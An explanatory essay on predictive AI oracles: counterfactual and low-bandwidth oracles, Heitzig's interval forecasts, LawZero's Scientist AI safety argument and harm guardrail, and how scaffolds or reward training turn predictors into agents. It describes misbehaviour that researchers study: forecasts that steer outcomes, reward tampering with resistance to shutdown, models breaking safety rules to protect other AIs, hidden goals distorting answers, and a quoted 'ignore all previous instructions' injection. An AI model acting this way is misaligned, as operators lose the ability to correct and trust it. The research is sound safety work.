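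The user can't get around an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer, so the two could influence events through each other. The same could happen if two companies ran counterfactual oracles on the same share price without coordinating their erasures.

In Holtman's version, the program only simulates the erasure while it plans, so users always get an answer. The program computes the answer that would be best in the simulated world, and the quality of that answer depends on how well it can model a world in which it said nothing.

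### Limiting the oracle to a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, users list answers they believe are safe, and the oracle chooses one. In the extreme case it can only answer yes or no, and it is hard to see how a single "yes" could persuade anyone to do anything. For longer answers, the users could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

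People read every answer, so this design can learn from every question. It can also handle questions whose answers are hard to check. If an official asks which of several research projects to fund, she can fund the project the oracle chooses and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Her judgment of what counts as better can be entirely subjective.

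The oracle must optimize only for the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Splitting one question between two oracles carries the same risk. Suppose the users think any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but if nobody can check either half until both have arrived, the combined message may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into small parts and check one part at a time.

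Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not stop an answer from making itself true. Suppose the town asks whether its theatre appeal will succeed, and donors treat "yes" as a probability of 1 and "no" as a probability of 0. If the oracle had stayed silent, "no" would have had a 70 percent chance of being right. Once donors hear the answer, however, "yes" and "no" each have an 80 percent chance of being right. The oracle's one-bit answer largely decides whether the town keeps its theatre, and the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer either answer.

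Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the problem and advise people to ask questions whose best answer stays the same when an answer is published. Somebody has to know enough about the likely reaction to identify those questions. The user also loses the explanation, which was one of the main attractions of Karnofsky's tool.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig thinks that counterfactual questions describe the wrong world, because they assume nobody will read the oracle's answer, when anyone who asks a question intends to read it. He wants to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-confirming answers, but not its influence, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it says.

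His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Requiring only that the set contain the true probability is not enough. In the startup example, the set containing only 0.1 would meet that requirement, and so would the set containing only 0.9, so the original choice would remain. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 would always meet the requirement but give the founder no information.

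Heitzig therefore sets a stricter condition. The reader may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, or ignore it altogether. If f(C′) is the true probability after the reader acts on a part C′ of the reported set C, then C must contain exactly the values that can result:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }

Ignoring the answer counts as acting on the empty part, so every valid set includes the baseline, which is the probability if the oracle had said nothing. If several sets are valid, the oracle reports the smallest, which always lies inside all the others. If the question isn't performative, the set contains a single ordinary probability.

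The smallest set can consist of scattered points, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that reports only unbroken intervals. He proves that, under two assumptions, this oracle reports the interval from the baseline to the self-confirming value reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast. The first assumption is that the true probability changes continuously with the announced one and never falls when the announced one rises. The second is that announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values.

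The theatre appeal meets these assumptions if donors who see a range react as they would to some value within it. If the oracle published the baseline of 0.3, the chance would be 0.38. If it published 0.38, the chance would be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.38, or 0.428. The next values are about 0.457 and 0.474, and each step covers 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.5. The oracle therefore reports the interval from 0.3 to 0.5.

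| How the oracle chooses its answer | Published answer | True chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected error on answers that people read | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| Smallest expected error on answers that nobody reads | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| The single value that confirms itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heitzig's interval | 0.3 to 0.5 | Between 0.38 and 0.5 |

The interval is true after the town reads it, and the oracle had no choice about what to report. But it is vaguer than necessary here, since 0.5 is the only self-confirming value and publishing it would have been accurate and precise. The bottom of the interval also describes a town that never heard the forecast, because donors who act on any value between 0.3 and 0.5 raise the chance to at least 0.38. Heitzig's objection to counterfactual answers therefore applies to part of his own answer.

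His design is more useful for questions like the founder's, where several answers confirm themselves, but it still involves a choice about which outcome comes true. In his numerical version of the startup example, the baseline of 0.4 is below the unstable value of 0.8, so repeated correction leads down to 0.1. The smallest valid set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered values up to 0.4, and leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Investors who read it would probably stay away from a company that could have had a 90 percent chance of success.

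Heitzig offers an alternative that must include every self-confirming value. For the startup, it gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which favours none of the three values but doesn't help the founder much. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. People would make that choice in advance and in public, so the oracle could not use it to steer towards an outcome of its own. This improves safety, even though the rule people pick will still favour some futures over others.

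The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to every set it might report, although it only observes their reaction to the set it publishes. Heitzig lists this among his open questions. He suggests using his rule for Scientist AI, the non-agentic design of Bengio and colleagues. For that design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a scaffold that chooses among self-fulfilling answers by explicit, audited criteria.

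## The case for a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that an oracle would pursue a reward, and tried to ensure that it could not earn one by manipulating its readers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to train a system that never acquires a goal. He and his colleagues proposed this design, which they call Scientist AI, in 2025, and that June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026, presents the group's formal safety argument.

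The central claim is that a system can predict agents without being one. A weather model forecasts where a hurricane will land without preferring one place over another. Similarly, a model could predict that a fraudster will lie to a bank, and explain what he hopes to gain, without caring whether he succeeds.

Bengio's group thinks current language models fall short of this because their training produces "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Human writing is full of ambition, flattery and self-preservation, so a model that learns to continue it may learn to imitate them. Training on human ratings makes the problem worse. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer in a wider set of controls. It suggests that imitation could explain some behaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

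### One claim on its way through the system

Suppose a manufacturer writes in a press release, "Our new heater is safe." An ordinary language model learns from this which words tend to follow which. Scientist AI would first rewrite the sentence as a record of who said what: "The manufacturer stated in a press release of 3 March 2026 that its new heater is safe." The new sentence is true even if the heater is unsafe. The group calls the rewriting epistemic contextualization and the result a communication act.

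Nearly all text goes through this step. Even "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. The exceptions are direct measurements, the output of programs that somebody has run, and proven mathematical results, which enter the data as plain facts.

The Predictor is a neural network that receives a statement, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after updating broad prior beliefs on all the data. The prior favours explanations with shorter descriptions. Nobody has observed whether the heater is safe, so the Predictor has to treat the heater's safety as a latent variable, a hidden fact that may help explain what people did observe.

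With invented numbers, suppose 90 percent of new heaters are safe. A manufacturer calls a safe heater safe 95 percent of the time, and an unsafe one 80 percent of the time. After the press release, the probability that this heater is safe is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91

The manufacturer's claim that the heater is safe has hardly changed the probability that it is, because the manufacturer would probably have made the claim anyway. If a laboratory then measures a surface temperature that occurs in 2 percent of safe heaters and 50 percent of unsafe ones, the probability of safety falls to about 0.30. The Predictor would still give a probability near 1 to "the manufacturer says the heater is safe", and the two answers don't conflict.

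No computer could do this calculation exactly for every statement people might ask about, so the network approximates it, either in one quick pass or with help from a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden causes. For the heater, the Explainer must propose the truth of the manufacturer's claim as one possible cause of the press release, and it might add "the thermostat is faulty". The Predictor then assigns a probability to each proposed cause. If it gives the faulty thermostat a probability of 0.7, and estimates the heater's probability of being safe as 0.04 with the fault and 0.9 without it, the overall probability that the heater is safe is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.30. The user can read the proposed causes as an explanation.

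The last stage is a scaffold with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm would be if people saw the answer, and how likely it would be if they didn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

rise = logit P(harm | answer released) − logit P(harm | no answer)

If releasing a prediction would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the user gets a "no prediction" symbol instead of a number. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, then estimates that releasing this figure has a 30 percent chance of causing harm, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 3.75, far above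 a threshold of, say, 0.5.

Log-odds are a lenient measure when the danger is already high. A release that raised the chance of harm from 30 to 40 percent would score only 0.44 and pass the same threshold, so designers would have to choose the threshold with such cases in mind. The rule also assumes that silence is the cautious choice. That is doubtful for the heater, because its owners would keep using it if they never heard about the 30 percent risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

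### Training that ignores what answers do

Careful handling of text would not by itself stop a predictor from steering the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who has to forecast his own team's result. If he cares only about being right, he can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive. The training objective, the updates to the network and the choice among saved versions must not depend on what happens when people read the answers, or on what anyone predicts or hopes will happen. A company that kept whichever version pleased its customers most would break this rule. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and is judged only by how closely its probabilities match the posterior for that dataset.

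The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an intervention, as if someone outside the system had set the published number, and works out what would follow. Publishing a number can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. This makes it more useful than Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which could describe only a world in which nobody read its answer.

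Developers may record the effects of released answers and include them in the data for a later training run, which restores part of the feedback loop between answers and outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeated retraining of this kind can settle on self-confirming answers even if no single run rewards influence. The 2026 safety argument covers one run at a time, so it does not rule this out.

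### The random walk

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes the idea precise with an example in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The system publishes a probability that the next step will go right, and the published number affects the marker's movement. If the system publishes any probability from 0.25 to 0.75, that becomes the actual probability. A forecaster that wanted the marker at position +5 could publish 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. All of its forecasts would be accurate, so no test of accuracy could reveal its preference.

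The paper rules this out with a symmetry. Swapping left and right throughout the future produces a world that was exactly as likely beforehand, so a forecaster with no stake should treat the two worlds alike. If Q(z) is its forecast of a step to the right from position z, then

Q(z) = 1 − Q(−z)

The forecast at 0 must therefore be 0.5, and any push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. The table applies the rule to three ways of steering.

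| Position | Towards +5 | Towards 0 | Towards the nearer of +5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| +7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Does the symmetry allow it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Bengio's group points out the gap in the second column, where the symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards a target that the mirror leaves in place. The same rule explains the third column, because it lets the forecaster steer towards a target as long as it steers equally towards the mirror image. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting place. No position is then special, so the symmetry blocks steering towards any of them.

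The other limit they state is more serious. The protection is limited by how many symmetries turn one outcome into a different, equally likely outcome that people can describe in a question. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. A future in which operators shut a system down is not an obvious mirror image of one in which they leave it running, so the random walk gives little idea of how much the rule would prevent in that case.

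The group proves that the ideal posterior has the symmetry. It doesn't require every network during training to have it, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors by accident. It requires only that training treat a network and its mirror image alike. Training could therefore still produce a lopsided network, and the main theorem is about how often it would produce a dangerous one.

### The bound

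Designers first name a harm, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor counts as dangerous if running it, with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper sorts Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. R_shell is the dangerous fraction of untrained networks, which have random settings, in the band where that fraction is highest. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.

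If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that fraction by up to 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by up to a million, the limit rises to one in a thousand. With a factor of a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem gives no assurance of safety.

The theorem holds because the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell within each band, and an average over bands can't exceed the largest value being averaged. It requires C_bad to be finite but doesn't require it to be small, so the result is reassuring only if there are separate reasons to think that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

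### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

R_shell should be small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The guardrail would have to approve about 100 harmful messages for each user, or about 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

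Bengio's group offers that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the risk can be much higher when errors are shared. Suppose one Predictor in 100 fails to recognize manipulation that sounds kind. That Predictor may approve all 10,000 messages, and the dangerous fraction is then 1 in 100. Neural networks reuse internal features for many questions, so errors with a common cause are likely.

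An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument, treating a Predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension for each question. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions bear on the harm. If the vectors point in random directions, those 100 questions account for 1 percent of a vector's squared length on average. If a Predictor is dangerous when they account for at least 10 percent, the appendix's formula puts the dangerous fraction below 10^−313. The group expects the exponent in C_bad to grow with the number of errors that must coincide, so training might multiply the fraction by e^100, or about 10^43, which would still leave it below 10^−270.

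These figures show why the group can accept an astronomically large C_bad, provided R_shell is small enough to offset it. But the figures assume that the arrows point in random directions. According to the appendix, the advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary without much change in its loss. A shared blind spot may be one such case. The group replies that a systematic misreading would conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence, and so would raise the loss. That is plausible for a common word such as "poison", but less so for a subtle kind of manipulation that the data rarely describe.

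A small C_bad is plausible for a different reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find a harmful strategy if that strategy earns reward. Consequence-invariant training never measures the effects of deployment, so it has no direct way to find the dangerous networks. It could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that training selects for, such as an unusually smooth loss.

The rate of such accidents is very hard to measure. Even if researchers could recognise a dangerous Predictor on sight, they would need about three million independent training runs, all safe, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. C_bad also compares trained networks with random networks of equally low loss, which random sampling would almost never find. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly. It suggests that red teams search narrow bands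 for dangerous Predictors, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm it. It also suggests testing whether gradients or other training data predict which networks are dangerous on a stand-in task. If they do, C_bad could be large.

### What rests on proof and what on assumption

The theorem is one part of a longer argument, and most of the other parts are requirements a future system would have to meet.

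| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| C_bad × R_shell limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| The ideal posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved within the paper's model |
| The training objective has the ideal posterior as its only minimum | Required of the design |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing | Assumed |
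| C_bad and R_shell are small | Informal argument |
| Questions phrased as facts keep their intended meaning in everyday subjects | Assumed, and open to testing |
| The ideal posterior, behind its guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed, or checked for each use |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but the risks from many acceptable answers can add up. If each answer raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects were additive, 1,000 answers would raise them by 10. That would increase the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 2 percent. The paper suggests giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but leaves the details to later work.

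A simpler result doesn't depend on the claims about C_bad. If the Predictor eventually matches the posterior, and the posterior is safe with its guardrail, then the Predictor will eventually be safe. But this result doesn't cover networks that don't yet fully match the posterior, which includes every real network.

The argument also relies on the posterior's own estimate of danger, which may be wrong. If the heater has a new, untested kind of battery, an honest Predictor could miss the hazard. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes that don't combine into a pattern. So the bound is of little use against harm that a single wrong approval could cause, such as the harm from releasing a software update with a hidden flaw into a power grid. Somebody also still has to specify the harm. The group writes that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably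 solve the alignment problem by itself. It thinks an imperfect one is good enough here, because only the guardrail uses the definition and training never optimises against it.

### The rewriting that nobody has automated

The approach starts with rewritten text, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists what the rewriting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Some cases will be hard. If the manufacturer publishes temperature readings from its own laboratory, for example, a program has to classify them as measurements or as claims about measurements. The group would treat doubtful material as a claim, and would handle the remaining errors with data checks and by having the system abstain when it is unsure.

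The group acknowledges that this caution creates another difficulty. If almost everything outside science enters the training data as a claim, the Predictor will see very few plain facts about politics, business or personal life. It might then learn to treat "the heater is safe" as another way of saying that people call it safe. The group replies that the Explainer must always include a claim's truth among the possible causes of someone making it, so training includes statements in factual form on every subject. A single hidden fact can also explain many separate reports, contradictions and measurements, which should make it a better explanation than a long list of unrelated statements.

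The reply works well for heaters, where fires and temperature readings eventually expose a false claim. It is weaker where almost all the evidence is what people say. If every source repeats the same error, "people believe this" and "this is true" explain the records about equally well. The group calls these premises empirical and proposes tests, such as asking the same question in both forms, or in translation, and comparing the answers. It says the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

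If the rewriting worked, it could also weaken a common attack on language models. An instruction hidden in a web page, such as "ignore all previous instructions", would reach the Predictor only as a report that somebody wrote those words. An attacker might still corrupt the training data or fool the rewriting program.

### Knowledge that never reaches words

A network may represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". A Predictor used as a guardrail would fail in this way if its inner layers represented that an update contains a back door while its stated probability of harm stayed low.

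The group's reply relies on the Explainer. A hidden cause affects the answer through sentences that people can read, and the Predictor has to give each sentence a probability. Training penalises violations of the rules of probability, so it would penalise a chain of reasoning that looked sensible but didn't support its conclusion. This check applies only to knowledge that the system can put into words, and the group concedes that the problem is not fully solved. A goal-directed process could in principle form inside the network and produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The group argues that this would be rare, because such a process would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way.

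According to a summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie", and people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. This is useful in a scientific adviser, because a user who gets no answer can look elsewhere. A guardrail must also raise its estimate of harm whenever it has grounds to. The design addresses this by refusing permission when the Predictor is uncertain, which works only if the withheld knowledge shows up as uncertainty.

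### Choosing among answers that make themselves true

The Predictor can estimate what would follow from each possible announcement, but the scaffold chooses which one to make. In Heitzig's founder example, the scaffold would find the self-confirming forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, then pick one by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast were self-confirming, it would release the one that came closest.

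One objection is that this only moves the power to choose a future from the network into ordinary code. The group accepts that the scaffold is sensitive to consequences, and replies that auditors can read its rules, unlike a preference hidden in a network's weights. That is an improvement, but a rule about harm won't settle most cases. If the specified harm is a mass-casualty attack, all three forecasts for the startup are equally harmless, and the designers need another way to decide whether the company survives. The rule also depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so errors in those would affect the choice.

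### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. In the press release announcing it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says it proposes experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero's *Research* page lists no trained Scientist AI, but it also omits the safety paper, so it may be out of date. The page does list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed a model's internal signals at one sentence of a text, the model could identify the sentence, which raises the possibility that a model could tell when it is in training. This result is a reason to worry about current models, but it does not test a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes.

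Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they would first be used as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, so the project would have to keep pace with the leading companies. The Canadian and German governments backed it with C$300 million in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A version at the scale of the leading models would cost billions, according to an estimate in Bengio's April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

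Wiblin reports two criticisms from unnamed critics. The first is that the approach would be less reliable in practice than in theory, which fits the number of unmet requirements in the safety argument. The second is that it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try, even without any assurance of success. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't address the concern about timing. *AI Safety* is more cautious and proposes surrounding the Predictor with independent checks, so that safety wouldn't depend on its estimates alone.

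### The price of giving up outcome rewards

LawZero claims in its press release that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theoretical argument is that rewriting text adds information and removes none, so anybody could recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions by asking the Predictor about the right set of statements. In principle, then, the design could express everything a language model can. The paper doesn't test whether a Predictor trained with the same data and computing power would match a language model, and it reports no measurement of any performance loss.

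Bengio told Wiblin that the system might even be more capable, because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin was sceptical because he thought companies would be investing in the method if that were so. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies in a fierce race focus entirely on small changes to their existing recipe. The lack of investment fits both Wiblin's doubt and Bengio's explanation, so it is weak evidence about the method.

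How much a developer would lose depends on which rewards the rule excludes. The rule may allow reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, since the reward depends on a fixed answer and not on what anybody does with it. A developer might therefore keep the gains from such training in the studies by Yue and colleagues. The rule clearly excludes training the Predictor on the results of its own actions, such as whether customers stayed after it handled their complaints. If a system can learn things from acting that it can't learn from records, the loss should be greatest on long jobs of that sort.

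Running the system could also take a lot of computation. If the Explainer proposed 20 sets of five causes for a question, the Predictor would have to evaluate 100 causes and 20 conclusions. The guardrail's two estimates of harm could require 240 more evaluations. This may not be a disadvantage against today's reasoning models, which also compute at length before they answer, but it would be a heavy burden for a guardrail that has to approve every step an agent takes.

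As a first experiment, the paper suggests training an existing language model further on rewritten text with the new objective, which would take less computing than training from scratch. Comparing the result with the original model would give some evidence about honesty and accuracy. To measure how much performance is lost by giving up outcome rewards, researchers would also need a third copy, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing, and a set of tasks long enough for experience of acting to make a difference.

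## How a predictor is turned into an agent, and which safety properties survive

Even a predictor with no preferences about outcomes can become the main part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that this happens when someone feeds the system's outputs, along with new observations, back into the next query. They avoid this loop when they want a non-agentic system, but someone who wants an agent could build it with a short program and no further training. A developer can also convert a predictor by training it to act. That changes the model itself, so it keeps fewer of its safety properties.

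### The loop

Suppose a small company wants its software to collect an overdue invoice. A scaffold can do this with a language model in four steps.

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of permitted actions (search the accounts, send an email, wait a day) and a record of everything so far.
2. The model returns text that names one action, such as an email to the customer.
3. The scaffold carries out the action.
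4. The scaffold adds the action and its result to the record, then returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the customer pays or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money. The model only returns text, as Karnofsky's tool would, but the whole system is an agent because nobody approves the steps.

On longer jobs, when the record grows too long, the scaffold can have the model summarise it or save notes in a file. The scaffold can also have the model split the goal into subtasks, such as finding out whether the customer received the invoice, and run a separate loop for each.

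The memory matters because Bengio's group relies partly on the system starting afresh with every query, which should make it harder for the system to become aware of its own situation or keep a hidden goal. In the loop, the model still stores nothing between queries, but the record carries information from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the contents of a query, and they suggest leaving out any reference to the AI. That advice is hard to follow when the query includes a record of the AI's own past actions.

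In June 2020, within weeks of getting programming access to OpenAI's GPT-3, someone connected the model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself in a loop. AutoGPT, a free scaffold released in spring 2023, let users type in a goal and had a newer model plan and carry out the subtasks. These early attempts mostly failed because the models made too many mistakes, though the code was adequate. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time is a useful adviser, but it has only a 1.5 percent chance of completing 40 steps without an error.

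### Taking the most promising option

In that loop the model names the action. A scaffold can also convert a system that does nothing but estimate probabilities. For each option a, the scaffold asks how likely the goal is if it takes that option, given the history h so far, and then takes the option with the highest answer:

a* = argmax P(goal | h, do(a))

Suppose the predictor gives payment a probability of 0.4 after a friendly reminder, 0.5 after a phone call and 0.7 after a threat of legal action. The scaffold sends the threat. All three estimates may be honest, and the predictor has no preference about whether the customer pays. The system as a whole still pursues payment, and it may lose the company a customer because nobody asked the predictor whether the threat would drive the customer away.

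*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, notes that judging whether a proposed action is promising amounts to approximating an action-value function. In reinforcement learning, this function gives the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation. A program that always takes the action with the highest value is a standard example of an agent. A predictor that judges actions well therefore needs only a line of code that picks the highest-valued action to become an agent.

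*Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock in a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The predictor and scaffold together pass this test, although neither is an agent alone. If customers started to ignore legal threats and the predictor received this information, its estimate for the threat would fall and the scaffold would phone the customer instead.

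Prediction and action are also closely related mathematically. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a view from theoretical neuroscience in which a goal is itself a probability distribution. In this view, the agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions by minimising quantities built from surprise. If the company's goal distribution gives payment a probability of 99 percent, an unpaid invoice is very surprising, so the agent acts to get the invoice paid.

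### The cost in queries

Suppose a job has five steps with ten options at each, which makes 10^5, or 100,000, complete plans. If the scaffold queries the predictor about every plan and each query takes two seconds, it needs about 56 hours. If it chooses one step at a time, it needs 10 × 5 = 50 queries, or 100 seconds, and it can use the result of each step when choosing the next.

How well the shortcut works depends on how the predictor models the later steps. Suppose an ordinary opening succeeds half the time whatever follows. An unusual opening succeeds 90 percent of the time if it is followed by one particular option out of ten, and never otherwise. If the predictor treats the next step as random, the unusual opening scores 0.09 and the scaffold rejects it in favor of the ordinary one. If the predictor predicts that the scaffold will choose the best next step, the unusual opening scores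 0.9. The shortcut therefore works best when the predictor has a good model of the agent it belongs to, which is the kind of self-knowledge that Bengio's group wants to keep out of its queries.

Most real jobs also have far too many options to list. Even a ten-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10^30 possible wordings, so some part of the system has to propose a few good ones. The queries can take a lot of computation too. If each one requires 120 evaluations, as in the earlier illustration of Scientist AI, 50 queries require 6,000.

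A model that has learned to name a good action directly needs only one query per step, or five for the whole job. Developers can run the slow method on many jobs and train the model to produce the actions that method chose, or they can let the model try actions and reinforce whatever succeeded. Either way, they do the search during training, and every later job takes less computation.

### What training to act does to the model

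Unlike a scaffold, reward training changes the model's weights (its learned parameters), and therefore what its outputs mean. Suppose the company's staff have responded to late payers with reminders 70 percent of the time, phone calls 25 percent and legal threats 5 percent. A predictor trained on their records reproduces those proportions. A developer then rewards the model whenever a customer pays, and customers pay as often as in the example above.

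A common version of this training adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p is the original probability of an action, r its average reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best achievable probabilities are proportional to

p(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

| Response | Before training | Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 70% | 29% | 3% |
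| Phone call | 25% | 29% | 8% |
| Legal threat | 5% | 42% | 89% |

The figures in the first column forecast what staff would do. The other figures show how often the model itself will take each action. They are not forecasts of anything, and nothing in the reward kept the model accurate about the staff.

The trained model must still contain a good deal of information about the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals has to contain a predictive model, and that an observer can recover it from the agent's choices. The observer offers the agent two goals: take one action and then see an event happen at most k times in n attempts, or take a different action and then see it happen more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it finds more achievable. If n is 10 and the agent switches from "more than" to "at most"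 when k rises from 6 to 7, its estimate of the event's probability is about 0.7.

So training a model to act doesn't necessarily destroy the predictor inside it. But this way of reading the prediction works only if the agent is pursuing the goal the observer gave it, and a safety researcher may doubt that it is.

Bengio and colleagues have a more specific worry about rewards, which are stored as numbers in a computer's memory. A simple model may learn to link high rewards with doing the job. A model that understands how developers trained it could conclude that the number was what mattered all along, and that it would get more reward by changing the number directly than by doing any job. They compare this to a bear that performs tricks for fish as a cub but can just take the fish as an adult. They argue that an AI agent like this would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off,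 since that would end the rewards.

They call tampering the optimal policy under mild assumptions, and cite evidence that leading models have shown weak forms of it in engineered tests. But an optimal policy is a limiting case, and the argument doesn't show how close any particular model comes to it. A real model may keep the habits that worked in training without ever reasoning about where the reward came from.

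A scaffold can produce a similar failure without reward training. If the company defines success as "the accounts show the invoice as paid" and lets the scaffold edit the accounts, an honest predictor will give that edit a probability of success close to 1. In this case, however, the faulty goal is written in the scaffold, where somebody can find and correct it.

### Who can convert a system

The developer can turn the oracle into an agent by building a scaffold or by training the model further. A customer with programming access can also build a scaffold, and can train the model if the developer sells that service. The developer can respond by limiting the number of queries, watching for signs of a loop and closing accounts. Offering the oracle only through a web page slows customers down, but a program can still type questions into the page and read the replies. A customer could also save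 thousands of answers and use them to train a smaller model that acts.

Anyone who holds the weights can use both routes and delete the guardrail, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues think regulations and treaties could reduce the risk of hostile actors doing this, but not eliminate it. The guardrail in their design is part of the code around the Predictor, so it protects people only as long as whoever runs the system keeps it.

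### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the code around a model can matter. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to discover the rules and the aim. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model in two scaffolds, which the testers call harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

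| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Both versions played the same games with the same available moves. The main difference was how much of its earlier thinking the model could use, and this change raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent while cutting the cost. Both versions are agents, so the result does not compare an agent with a tool.

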